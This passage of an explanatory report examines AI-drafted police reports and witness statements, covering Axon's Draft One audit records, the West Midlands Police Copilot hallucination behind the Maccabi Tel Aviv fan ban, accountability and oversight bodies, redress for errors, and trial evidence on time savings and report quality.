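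Draft One did not keep the AI's first draft after the officer closed the window. If a finished report contained a false or biased sentence, the system had no record of whether the officer or the AI had written it.

Departments also struggled to find out which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. It could do so because it required a notice to readers in each one, which also allowed basic auditing through a search for the words "Draft One".

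Axon had better information than some of its customers. When a journalist asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, an Axon representative first said there was no filter for them, but the company then exported the data from its own internal tracking. Axon had also told Frederick about a software bug that let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports at least three times.

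EFF says Axon designed Draft One to avoid accountability. EFF opposes all use of AI to write police reports, so its reading of Axon's motives calls for some caution. But an Axon product manager confirmed at a public roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design" because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

Axon's defence is that police reports have always worked this way. It told Ars Technica that officers remain responsible for the content, as with any report, and that normally only the final, approved version is saved. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type.

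The comparison is weak because an officer typing alone writes every version. With Draft One, the software writes the first version and the officer is supposed to correct it, so the difference between the first draft and the final report is the best evidence of whether the officer did. The manager was right that saving drafts creates extra work, since someone may have to find, read and hand over each one.

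### Has the product changed?

Axon has fixed some of these problems. Axon (2025) announced in its third-quarter 2025 newsletter that departments could run their own reports on who used Draft One and how many drafts they generated, so EFF's complaint that departments could not easily measure their own use is out of date.

The larger change is an option to keep the original AI draft, which Axon planned to release in December 2025 in response to new legislation. The May 2026 manual explains how to download these drafts, though parts of it still describe the feature as forthcoming. The option is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies first. It is available only to American police, so a British force with the same product could not turn it on.

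A department that uses the option can still break California's law by choosing the wrong settings. One setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, the draft will be deleted too soon, and Axon warns such departments to leave the setting off. If police redact a report's narrative because a court has ordered part of the record sealed, Axon's records software deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it.

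The notice to readers is also easy to leave out. A department can have Draft One add one automatically, but officers can delete it before copying the text. They can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks them to sign the declaration. The log would still show that the officer requested a draft, but a prosecutor reading the report would not see the log.

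In June 2025, Axon described how it studies officers' edits by having its own language model compare Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submit (Axon, 2025). The company says that no employees look at the data and that a filter removes personal details. A similar comparison could help a police department measure how its officers review drafts, as long as someone checked the model's conclusions.

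### What a usable audit trail contains

An audit trail should let someone who was not there work out how each important statement got into a summary. The table compares the records needed for this with those Draft One keeps, according to Axon's manual.

| Record | What it can show | What Draft One keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording and transcript | What people said, and what the software heard | The log identifies the recordings used |
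| Officer's added notes | Where a detail missing from the recording came from | Only the fact that the officer added something |
| Instructions and settings | Whether someone steered the result | Incident type, seriousness and arrest, plus changes to the department's settings |
| Model version | Whether an expert is testing the same software | Not among the listed log entries |
| First draft | What the software wrote | Optional, off by default |
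| Edits | What people changed, and in what order | Edited versions of the draft are not saved |
| Approval | Who accepted the text, and what they declared | The officer's name and the full declaration |

The most serious gap in the records is that Draft One works the officer's notes into the text without storing them. If the saved first draft includes a claim that a man smelled of alcohol, and nobody mentions this on the recording, a reader can't tell whether the officer noticed the smell and typed it in or the software made it up.

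The model version matters because the software changes. Axon says it is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style over time, so the same recording could produce a different draft a year later. An expert checking whether the software tends to make a particular mistake needs to know which version and rules it was using.

### How a defence lawyer could use it

The shop theft described at the beginning shows why these records matter. Suppose police later identify a suspect and prosecutors charge him. In the report, the man "ran" from the shop, which makes him look guilty, and the manager's admission that she never saw his face is missing.

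The defence lawyer starts with the recording. Nobody mentions running, and the manager clearly says she didn't see the man's face. The lawyer now knows the report is wrong but not why, so next the lawyer compares it with the first draft.

If "ran" appears in the first draft, the software may have invented it without the officer noticing, or the officer may have put it in the notes. If it appears only in the final report, someone added it later. The lawyer can ask the officer about either possibility under oath. EFF warns that an officer caught telling a different story in court could blame the AI and admit only to careless editing. The lawyer can check that excuse against the first draft.

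The missing admission could matter even more. If the first draft also leaves it out, the software omitted it and the officer didn't notice, but if the first draft includes it, someone deleted a fact that helped the suspect. The final report is the same either way, but a deletion is much worse for the prosecution.

If the log records times, they can also be used to judge how carefully the officer may have checked the draft. Reading 600 words at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes. If the officer signed after 40 seconds, the lawyer can reasonably ask whether the officer read the draft at all. A longer gap is weaker evidence, because the officer may have been doing something else.

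SB 524 requires police to keep the first draft but gives the defence no new right to see it. The defence lawyer has to rely on the ordinary disclosure rules, including American prosecutors' constitutional duty, established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. A draft containing the manager's deleted admission would be a strong candidate for disclosure under that duty. The lawyer can learn from the notice on the report that there should be a draft to ask for.

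### Drafts as unused material in England and Wales

The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code of practice already require police in England and Wales to retain material that may be relevant to an investigation. The code includes draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. If a witness corrects a software-written draft before signing it, the police should almost certainly keep the original.

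Unused material is anything relevant that the prosecution does not rely on. When a case requires a full schedule of this material, a disclosure officer lists and describes each item for the prosecutor. The prosecutor must then give the defence anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the accused.

In the parking dispute, suppose the software had written "lunged" and the neighbour had changed it back to "stepped" before signing. The police would have to keep and list the draft because it differed from the signed statement. The draft might help the defence argue that her account had changed. To protect an honest witness, the police would also need to keep the interview recording, which would show that she had said "stepped" all along.

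A tool that deletes its drafts could therefore leave a British force without material that the code requires it to keep, and would not spare the force the "disclosure headaches" that Axon's manager wanted to avoid. The code is less specific about drafts of handover notes and case summaries, so police would have to decide whether to keep them based on their relevance to the case.

Recording how each AI draft was changed takes time. Suppose a force uses AI to draft 10,000 witness statements a year, and someone spends ten minutes comparing each draft with the signed version and describing the differences. That would take nearly 1,700 hours a year, or about one full-time job, before any prosecutor looked at the results. Software could find the changed words much faster, but a person would still have to decide whether a change from "lunged" to "stepped" mattered.

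Police generally don't have to prepare a schedule for a magistrates' court case in which they expect a guilty plea, although prosecutors must still disclose early on some material that would help the defence. Skipping the schedule saves a lot of work, but it also means the defence may never hear about a faulty draft in the cases where nobody questions the witness.

### The UK's transparency register

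The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK government's format for telling the public about algorithmic tools. A public body fills in a record that explains in plain language what a tool does and why the body uses it, then gives technical details such as the supplier, the data, the role of human reviewers and the main risks. The government publishes the record online.

The standard covers tools that deal with the public directly and tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A program that summarises case files for charging decisions could reasonably fall into the second group. Central government departments and some of their agencies must publish records, but local police forces can choose whether to take part, so the number of records from police forces in the register is a poor guide to how many tools they use.

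Even a complete register would serve only the general public. An officer interviewing a victim would still need to tell them that the force uses software to draft witness statements, although a record might already explain this.

### Does notice raise or lower trust?

Being open about AI may not make people trust the police more. CENTRIC's respondents found explanation the least reassuring safeguard, although the survey did not ask about notices on documents.

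Experiments outside policing suggest that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI, including professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when someone else exposed their use of AI.

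None of the 13 experiments involved a police report, and the results may not apply to one, because a prosecutor can ask for the recording behind a report and a juror hears the officer questioned in court. The lower ratings from Adams's supervisors don't show the effect of disclosure either, because the supervisors didn't know which reports involved AI. A direct test would give prosecutors identical reports with and without a notice, plant errors in some of the reports, and measure how much the prosecutors trusted the text and how often they asked for the recording.

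A notice on a police report should make readers check the parts that matter. Some loss of trust might be useful, since a prosecutor who trusts a report slightly less may be more willing to open the recording. But the notice could make readers doubt accurate reports as much as faulty ones. It could also become so common that readers stop noticing it, especially if it says only that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". A time stamp beside each important claim would give readers something they could check.

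Officers who expect a notice to make their reports less persuasive have a reason to delete it. Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure suggests that deleting it could backfire if a defence lawyer finds the log.

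## Who answers for a wrong summary, and who checks the police?

Logs and saved drafts can help establish how an error got into a police document. Someone still has to answer for the error, and someone outside the force needs the power to investigate it. Both needs became clear in England in the winter of 2025–26, when false information from Microsoft Copilot, which an officer also used in the Gibson case, helped end a chief constable's career.

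Someone at West Midlands Police used Copilot to search for information, not to summarise an interview, and the results went into a briefing that summarised intelligence from many sources. Several people who should have caught the error missed it, and an error in an AI-generated summary could be missed in the same way.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had to plan for a match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A Safety Advisory Group convened by the city council considered whether Maccabi's fans could attend, and relied heavily on the police to assess the risk. The force at first planned to host the fans, but changed its mind after an online meeting on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

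On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give tickets to Maccabi's fans. After public criticism, including from the Prime Minister, the group agreed to reconsider on 24 October and asked the force to put its evidence in writing. The resulting report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but that match never took place.

Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, set out the order of events in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary. The false AI match was in the report of 24 October, but not in the oral briefing the group heard before it decided on the ban on 16 October. Cooke still thought the report's errors would already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. Jacques (2026) simplifies these findings in *West Midlands Police chief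 constable retires amid criticism*, reporting that the inspectorate concluded the force had used false AI intelligence to justify the ban.

AI may have played a larger part through other claims. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, also traces some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam to Copilot. Some of that information was in a letter the force sent to the group on 10 October, before the ban. The letter claimed that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors about one person who ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The MPs do not say which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

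People also made errors that did not involve software. The 24 October report gave the force's own estimate that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but the Dutch police put the number at 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had affected the force's case against the fans.

### Two denials and a correction

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice gave MPs a wrong explanation for the false match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and blamed one person's Google search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had taken command of the operation in October, added that "AI was not used".

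Some people in the force knew by then that this was wrong, but the Committee found that nobody had told Guildford. Meanwhile, another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the Committee on 12 January. Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, quotes his "profound apology" and his explanation that he had honestly believed what he told MPs.

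Cooke sent his letter two days later, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. GB News' *Disgraced West Midlands Police chief retires after Israeli fan ban row* reports that she said she had no power to remove him. That power belonged to Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, who declined to use it, according to LBC. Guildford retired on 16 January, saying that a "political and media frenzy" around his position was harming the force. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reported his payment.

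Guildford can still be investigated although he has retired. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the most serious allegations against police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a member of staff. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence but had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

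### Which checks failed, and which worked?

Anyone with a list of old fixtures could have exposed the false match in minutes. The force had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, and the force's most senior officers approved it. The Committee also saw evidence that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. If a note beside the sentence had identified Copilot as its source, the senior officers would have had a reason to check it, and the later denials would have been almost impossible.

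The force also missed a warning sign. According to Guildford, an officer first searched a national football intelligence system and found nothing relevant. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no record of any incidents. One MP suggested that this lack of records was the answer the officer needed, but the search continued until Copilot produced a match. Language models are prone to this kind of mistake because they can produce a plausible answer even when there is no true one.

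Some of the outside bodies did little better. The Safety Advisory Group asked the police for a clearer explanation but did not test the answers, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Foster told MPs in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it. The Committee thought he had put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. Cooke was more sympathetic, because the force had not briefed Foster properly.

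*The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about claims in the leaked report, and the police did not recognise some of them. MPs twice asked about the match in public and got a false answer each time. The inspectors traced the match to Copilot after collecting about 200 documents and interviewing 20 people, whereas the MPs depended on what senior officers knew or had bothered to find out.

### Should the officer who signs always be responsible?

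The IOPC is examining what each person did. It alleges that the member of staff took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who compiled the report allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it. The IOPC considers all three cases possible gross misconduct, while the two other officers face less serious allegations. Microsoft is not under investigation, because the IOPC deals with the police, not their suppliers.

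A simpler rule would hold whoever signs a document responsible for everything in it. Everyone would know in advance who is accountable, and a defence lawyer would have a person to question. The rule also addresses the public's greatest worry, that police will blame the software, and it gives officers a reason to read every sentence. Suppliers like it too, because it keeps responsibility away from them.

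In the parking dispute, the rule gives a fair result. The software changed the neighbour's word, but the officer who took her statement had the recording and could have found the error.

Now suppose a different officer approves a case summary drawn from 12 witness statements, but the software failed to load one of them and gave no warning. The missing statement says that the suspect was somewhere else. The summary reads well and doesn't list its sources. The officer checks every sentence against the file and finds each one supported. A very careful officer might still notice the gap, but the rule would punish this officer for a fault the software didn't report. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

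The rule also works badly when errors are predictable. The force in the earlier example could expect its reviewers to miss about 160 faulty summaries a year, though nobody could say in advance which ones. If its managers only discipline individual officers, they should expect about as many the next year. Officers who see colleagues punished for errors those colleagues could not have found may also keep quiet about mistakes they discover later.

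Under a better rule, the officer who signs a document would always have to explain it, correct it and give evidence about it. The officer would be at fault, and face discipline, only if a careful officer with the same material and time would have found the error.

This rule would not have protected Guildford. The Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". After MPs asked him about AI on 1 December, he had five weeks to find out before he appeared again, and the authority to question anyone in the force. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a chief constable than for a constable who has ten minutes and no access to the source.

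### What supervisors, forces and vendors control

A supervisor can look for patterns across many summaries. If one officer approves every long report within 40 seconds, the supervisor should notice and act. A supervisor who only adds a second signature gives the next reader false reassurance.

The force chooses the tool, its settings and the time officers have to check its output. If it allows 15 minutes to check the statement from a 40-minute interview, it has accepted that its officers won't hear most of the recording again, and it should answer for the errors that follow. A UK government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), makes chief officers responsible for deciding when and how their forces use AI. It also says that forces should make clear who is accountable for the performance of the AI and for how staff use its output. A rule that covers only the signing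 officer deals with how the output is used, but not with how well the AI performs.

A force cannot meet its duties just by banning unapproved tools. Copilot was involved in both the West Midlands and the Gibson cases. In October 2026, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* reported that the IOPC was also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective over alleged use of Copilot in criminal cases. A general assistant is harder to control than Draft One, which officers use for one task and which logs their requests. Forces need to know what staff ask a general assistant where it is allowed, and need a way to detect its use where it is banned.

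The vendor knows things that its customers can't easily discover, such as which version had a fault and how often the software failed in tests. It should answer for the accuracy of its sales claims, tell every affected customer when it finds a defect, and keep the records needed to investigate it. A buyer can write these duties into the contract, and should also test the vendor's claims itself. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025) describes a gunshot detector that was said to be 97 per cent accurate before an independent review put the figure at 14 per cent.

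### Could a vendor gain from the wording of reports?

Responsibility is harder to assign when the vendor has an interest in a report's content. In August 2026 the ACLU argued that a vendor may gain from how its products appear in police reports. Axon, for example, makes both Tasers and Draft One, software that drafts police reports.

Suppose an officer fires a Taser at a man, who falls and fractures his skull. One draft might say that the Taser "brought the man under control" and that he was later found to have a head injury. Another might say that he fell and hit his head when the officer fired the Taser. If the man sues Axon, the second version helps him more. Officials and researchers who use police reports to study Taser injuries might also miss cases described in the first way.

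This possible conflict of interest does not prove that any draft has favoured Axon's products. A bias could also arise without anyone at the company intending it, because a developer who thinks of the Taser as a safe device might see nothing wrong with the first version. The risk has some limits, since the officer can change the wording and Draft One's default block on incidents that lead to an arrest would rule out many Taser cases. But departments can lift the block, and an officer who fired the Taser may also prefer the gentler version.

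An independent tester could look for the bias by giving the software pairs of recordings that differ only in whether the officer uses a Taser or another maker's device. Reviewers who don't know which device each draft describes could then compare how clearly the drafts link the device to the injury. Until someone runs this test, a department could require officers to write any account of force without an AI draft.

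### Who could oversee the police from outside?

The public wants independent oversight but does not specify who should provide it. British proposals and existing bodies differ most in whether they can compel a police force to act.

| Body | Powers | Independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUSTICE's standards body | Set mandatory standards and help forces test tools against them | Independent of police forces and suppliers | Proposed in December 2025 |
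| CENTRIC's statutory authority | Would depend on the law that created it | Could be strong if the law protected its budget and appointments | Proposed |
| Local ethics committees | Usually advise, and cannot stop a project | Outside members, but they rely on the force for information | Exist in some areas |
| Citizens' panel | Advise on standards and acceptable uses | Depends on who chooses the members and the questions | Proposed as part of JUSTICE's body |
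| PoliceAI | Test tools, fund their adoption and run a public register | Inside policing, ultimately accountable to the Home Secretary | Launched in June 2026 |

JUSTICE, a British law reform organisation, wants one central body instead of experiments by 43 separate forces. The body would put its standards in statutory codes of practice, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic work in England and Wales. That regulator can investigate work that may put a case at risk and order an organisation to stop it. Courts can take a breach of its code into account. If AI-generated summaries had a similar code, a defence lawyer could ask whether the software behind a statement had passed the required tests, and the force would need an answer.

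CENTRIC's proposed authority would also have a basis in law, so a home secretary could not abolish it just by ending a grant. But a legal basis does not guarantee useful powers. To oversee police summaries, the authority would need access to recordings and first drafts, the right to publish its findings and the power to suspend a tool. Without the power to suspend, it could show that a tool was dangerous but could not stop officers from using it.

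Local ethics committees can act faster and know the force better. The West Midlands force and the commissioner set one up in 2019 to advise on data projects, and the committee's outside experts questioned the force about proposed algorithms. Such a committee can improve a project before it starts, but it reviews only what the force brings to it, and nobody would have brought it an unauthorised Copilot search. A committee is a poor safeguard against improvised use unless it can inspect logs and talk to staff without going through senior officers.

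### Can PoliceAI check the tools it promotes?

The government has based PoliceAI, its new national centre, at the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The centre's AI Lab is supposed to test commercial products for accuracy and bias before forces use them. Another team will help forces adopt approved tools, partly by funding set-up and training. Its first-year plans include faster adoption of assistants for case files and disclosure, trials of transcription tools, and safeguards for Copilot, so the centre is meant to spread AI-generated summaries, among other things.

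PoliceAI will also run a public register of the AI tools police use, listing each tool's purpose, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The government expects every chief constable to complete it and says it will act if any do not. That would make it stronger than the existing transparency register, which police forces can ignore. But police leaders will have a say in what the register discloses, so outsiders may not learn about the failures that matter most.

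According to the factsheet, PoliceAI will not decide whether using a tool is ethical, and chief officers will keep responsibility for operational decisions. The factsheet lists no power for PoliceAI to order a force to stop using a tool. PoliceAI's director answers to the College's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary. The Home Office funds PoliceAI through a grant, and PoliceAI's annual objectives must match the Home Secretary's priorities.

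There is a good case for having the same organisation test AI tools and help police forces adopt them. Testers need to understand how officers work, and a shared laboratory can afford checks that a small force could not. If the lab finds that a tool leaves negatives out of interview summaries, the adoption team can withhold funding until the supplier fixes it. JUSTICE also proposes a body that would both help forces to innovate and set standards for them.

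If PoliceAI spends a year promoting a case-file assistant and then finds that it leaves out evidence of innocence, publishing the result would damage PoliceAI's own record. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split those jobs in 1974. PoliceAI can reasonably test and recommend tools, but a separate body should set the pass mark, see the full results and be able to suspend a tool that fails.

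Alex Murray, the interim director of PoliceAI, seems to accept at least part of this. In December 2025, as the police chiefs' lead on AI, he backed JUSTICE's call for a central standards body. JUSTICE's *AI in policing*, its summary of the same research, says this body should be independent, which PoliceAI is not.

Existing oversight does little to fill the gap. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), an MP or peer asked in February 2026 what part the Home Office played in overseeing pilots of new police AI that handled sensitive personal data. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, pointed to guidance the department had helped fund. Guidance can help a careful force, but it does not reveal when a force ignores it. The government also plans to abolish police and crime commissioners, so whoever replaces them will need the power to remove a chief constable and enough information to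 know when to use it.

### What could community participation add?

JUSTICE recommends a citizens' panel or assembly within its standards body. Members could help decide which uses are acceptable, what victims should hear before an interview and which errors count as serious. They would be less useful for finding hidden software faults without technical help and access to records.

The West Midlands case suggests a practical reason to include the people a decision affects. The force consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, but spoke to representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. A member of the Trust had warned that he did not speak for that community. The Committee thought this failure might have weakened the decision, because the force heard many objections to the match and few opposing views. Local Jewish representatives might have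 questioned the force's claims about Maccabi's fans before it became committed to them.

A force can also overstate how much it has consulted the public. Officers told the Safety Advisory Group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns, which gave the false impression that the force had consulted those groups directly. To prevent this, a citizens' panel could publish its own account of what the police asked, what its members replied and any advice the police rejected.

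Choosing members is also difficult. Councillors who had campaigned against the Maccabi match sat on the Safety Advisory Group, and the MPs could not rule out political influence on its advice. They recommended keeping elected politicians off such groups. People with strong views, particularly those who distrust the police, still need to be heard, but they should not be the only outsiders consulted or decide cases they are campaigning on.

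### What can someone harmed by an error do?

The Maccabi fans missed a match, and nothing could undo that. Someone police wrongly charge because of an AI-generated summary may have more to lose, and finding out about the error is often the hardest step.

A case in Derbyshire is an early example of how prosecutors might handle this. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* reported that an officer was under investigation and no longer on frontline duties. This may or may not be the detective in TechSpot's later report. PCWPlus' *AI-jal készülhettek rendőrségi bizonyítékok Nagy-Britanniában*, a Hungarian article based on *The Sunday Times*, adds that the CPS was contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected. The allegations are unproven, but the CPS is right to contact them now, because a defendant can't challenge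 evidence without a reason to doubt it. Defence lawyers and courts should also be told when a force or vendor finds a fault in software, and good audit trails would make it possible to identify the affected cases.

The next step depends on how far the case has gone. In the parking dispute, suppose the man pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court and learned a year later that the neighbour had said "stepped". In England and Wales, his guilty plea would normally prevent him from appealing against the conviction in the Crown Court. He could ask the magistrates to reopen the case or apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send a possible miscarriage of justice back to the courts even after a guilty plea. For a minor assault, many people would give up before reaching that stage.

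Compensation is even harder to get. The government's scheme for miscarriages of justice requires a new fact that shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. The recording would weaken the case against the man, but it might not prove him innocent. He could instead claim under data protection law, which requires police to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and allows compensation for distress. But he would have to show that the force broke the law, and a court might find that its checks were reasonable.

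He could also complain to the force or, in a serious case, have the IOPC look into it. That might lead to an apology, new training or discipline for an officer, but the IOPC cannot overturn a conviction. JUSTICE lists effective redress among the conditions for using AI in policing. For a wrong summary, workable redress would require the force to tell the person about the error, correct every copy it had sent out and pay for legal advice on reopening the case.

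Victims also need a remedy when an error leads the police to drop a strong case. In England and Wales, many victims can ask the police or the CPS to review a decision not to charge. But a reviewer who reads the same summary will probably reach the same conclusion, so anyone reviewing a case that involved AI should start with the recording.

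## Do the tools save time or improve reports once checking is counted?

Most of the safeguards the public asks for take up someone's time, and saving time is the main reason police buy these tools. The useful measure is therefore the net time saving:

net time saving = time to write without AI − (time to generate + check + correct + record)

"Record" here means keeping the drafts and noting what changed, so that the police can account for them later.

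Suppose an officer in England needs 40 minutes to write a witness statement. The software produces a draft in two minutes, but the officer then spends 20 minutes checking it against the interview recording, 12 correcting it and six logging the draft and the changes. The total is still 40 minutes, so the officer saves no time.

A faster model could save this officer two minutes at most. A more accurate one would help more by reducing the 12 minutes of corrections, but the officer would still have to check the text to know it was accurate. Cutting the check from 20 minutes to three would save 17 minutes, but a review that fast may be a poor one.

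### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on time comes from *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the first experiment on AI-assisted police reports. In May 2024, a few weeks after Axon launched Draft One, the researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it and 43 to write as usual. Officers had to open a report in the records system before they generated a draft, so the system's time stamps covered drafting, checking and correcting as well as data entry. The trial produced 755 reports.

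The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how long the reports took. The table gives their results for all reports and for three narrower groups, with ranges calculated from their published standard errors. A minus sign means AI saved time.

| Reports included | Number | Average without AI (minutes) | Difference with AI (minutes) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
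| All but the longest 5 per cent | 717 | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The first row shows the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, but its range is so wide that we can learn very little from it. The range even includes the 82 per cent saving in Axon's marketing. Some reports stayed open for a very long time, probably because officers left them unfinished while they did something else, so the times varied about 11 times as much as the researchers had expected when they decided how many reports they needed.

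The other rows are more informative. With the slowest 5 per cent of reports excluded, the range allows a saving of at most about four minutes on a 47-minute report. However, the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and excluding slow reports could distort the comparison if the software affected which reports were slow. A further analysis, which kept every report but reduced the influence of extreme ones, estimated a saving of about 2 per cent, with a range from 20 per cent less time to 20 per cent more. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year found no significant change either.

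The trial is therefore good evidence against a saving anywhere near 82 per cent, but only weak evidence against a saving of a few minutes. Adams goes further on RTI International's podcast, saying that the tool saved no time at all and that other departments, which he doesn't name, have since found the same. One may be Anchorage, Alaska, whose police gave up Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF reported in 2025 that reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time officers there saved by generating them.

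Adams and colleagues offer two explanations for the result in Manchester. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so the software replaced less typing than it seemed to. The narrative is also only part of a report, because officers fill in a separate entry for each person they spoke to and each item of property they took. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 50-minute report, even an 82 per cent cut in writing time saves only 16 minutes, or about a third of the total, before counting the time spent on any extra checking.

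### Why did half the officers report a saving?

Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed Manchester's officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48 per cent said it had saved them time.

Adams says on the podcast that these officers were wrong, and that confirmation bias led them to believe the tool saved time because they needed it to. But an average cannot show that any particular officer was mistaken. If half the officers saved ten minutes a report and the other half lost ten, the average saving would be zero, and half of them would still be correct to report a benefit.

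Another result from the survey better supports Adams. Officers who had used the tool did not differ significantly from those who had not in how useful they thought it was or whether they thought it improved speed and quality. If using the software barely changed officers' opinions of it, those opinions probably came from their expectations. The ACLU suggests another reason: correcting a machine's work may be more interesting than writing from scratch, so the time seems to pass faster.

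A police chief who wants to know whether a tool saves time should check time stamps as well as ask the officers who use it.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The main British evidence is Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's evaluation of the Hertfordshire pilot, in which a tool called ADA drafted victims' statements. The evaluation, published by the Open University in March 2025, covers only ADA's first version. It combines interviews with staff, including three officers who had used the tool, with an analysis of the statements and the force's own data on how long incidents took.

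When an incident led to an investigation, the video call took six minutes longer with ADA and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. When there was no crime to investigate, the call took two minutes longer and the paperwork 12 minutes longer. The evaluators combined these into an average of 18.5 extra minutes per incident.

They don't explain how they weighted the two groups, but the figure fits if about 11 per cent of incidents were investigations, which is also the share of calls that needed a statement. If so, the average hides most of the extra time ADA took in the cases that matter here. It added nearly an hour when the police had an offence to investigate.

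The evaluators estimated that using ADA for every incident would add 43 to 67 minutes to a shift. DESIblitz, a British news site, reports a claim that the tool would save officers an hour a day.

The measured figures are also uncertain. Officers had used ADA on too few real incidents for a firm estimate, and they were still finding faults for the developer to fix. Many worked in the video team for only three to six months, so they left just as they were getting good at using the software. Calls may also have been longer because officers took more care over their questions. The evaluators call the evidence on productivity inconclusive. In a summary published by the ACLU in 2026, Adams lists the 18.5 minutes among the independent findings without that caution.

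Video interviews appear to save far more time than ADA could. An incident handled by video took 43 minutes of officer time on average, compared with four hours and 18 minutes when officers attended in person. Part of that gap arises because the force sends officers to the urgent cases, but the video team was already saving time before it had a language model.

#### What the statements were like

The evaluators compared 14 statements drafted by ADA with eight written by officers. ADA made fewer than half as many grammatical errors (3.9 per statement against 8.8), but its statements were harder to read. They scored 53 on a standard readability scale, while the officers' scored 63; a score of 60 to 70 counts as plain English. ADA also used an academic style much more often, which is a fault in a document meant to record a witness's own words.

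An officer and ADA each produced a statement from the same interview with a woman who had tried to call 999. The officer wrote that her partner knocked the phone out of her hand, while ADA wrote that he took it from her and disconnected the call, which sounds more deliberate. The evaluators do not say which version matched the interview, so the error could have been the officer's. The officer also gave exact dates where ADA wrote "on a Sunday morning". The evaluators thought a careful officer might rewrite half of ADA's text.

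The invented description of a woman's height and hair, mentioned earlier, was one of several hallucinations in the pilot's error log. In another case, ADA added that the weather was clear and that "there were no obstructions to my view", though the witness had said neither. When a suspect's identity is disputed, courts in England and Wales consider how well the witness could see, so this invention could have made weak evidence look reliable.

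#### What later versions changed

The developer, Anathem, quickly fixed some early faults, such as the software replacing swear words with asterisks and picking up background noise. But some of the fixes caused new errors elsewhere.

For version 2, officers asked for a page where they could check names, places and times before the software wrote anything. They also wanted the software to show which parts of the transcript supported each point the prosecution had to prove. Both features could reduce the time spent checking and correcting, which erased version 1's advantage. Version 2 was ready for testing by March 2025. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* says version 2 should produce better statements, but gives no results.

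### Are AI-assisted reports better?

A tool that saved no time could still be worth having if it improved the reports. The blind study in which American supervisors failed to identify AI-assisted reports also compared their quality with that of reports written without AI. Adams and his colleagues collected 354 ratings of the 80 reports from a randomised trial and found no reliable difference in overall quality.

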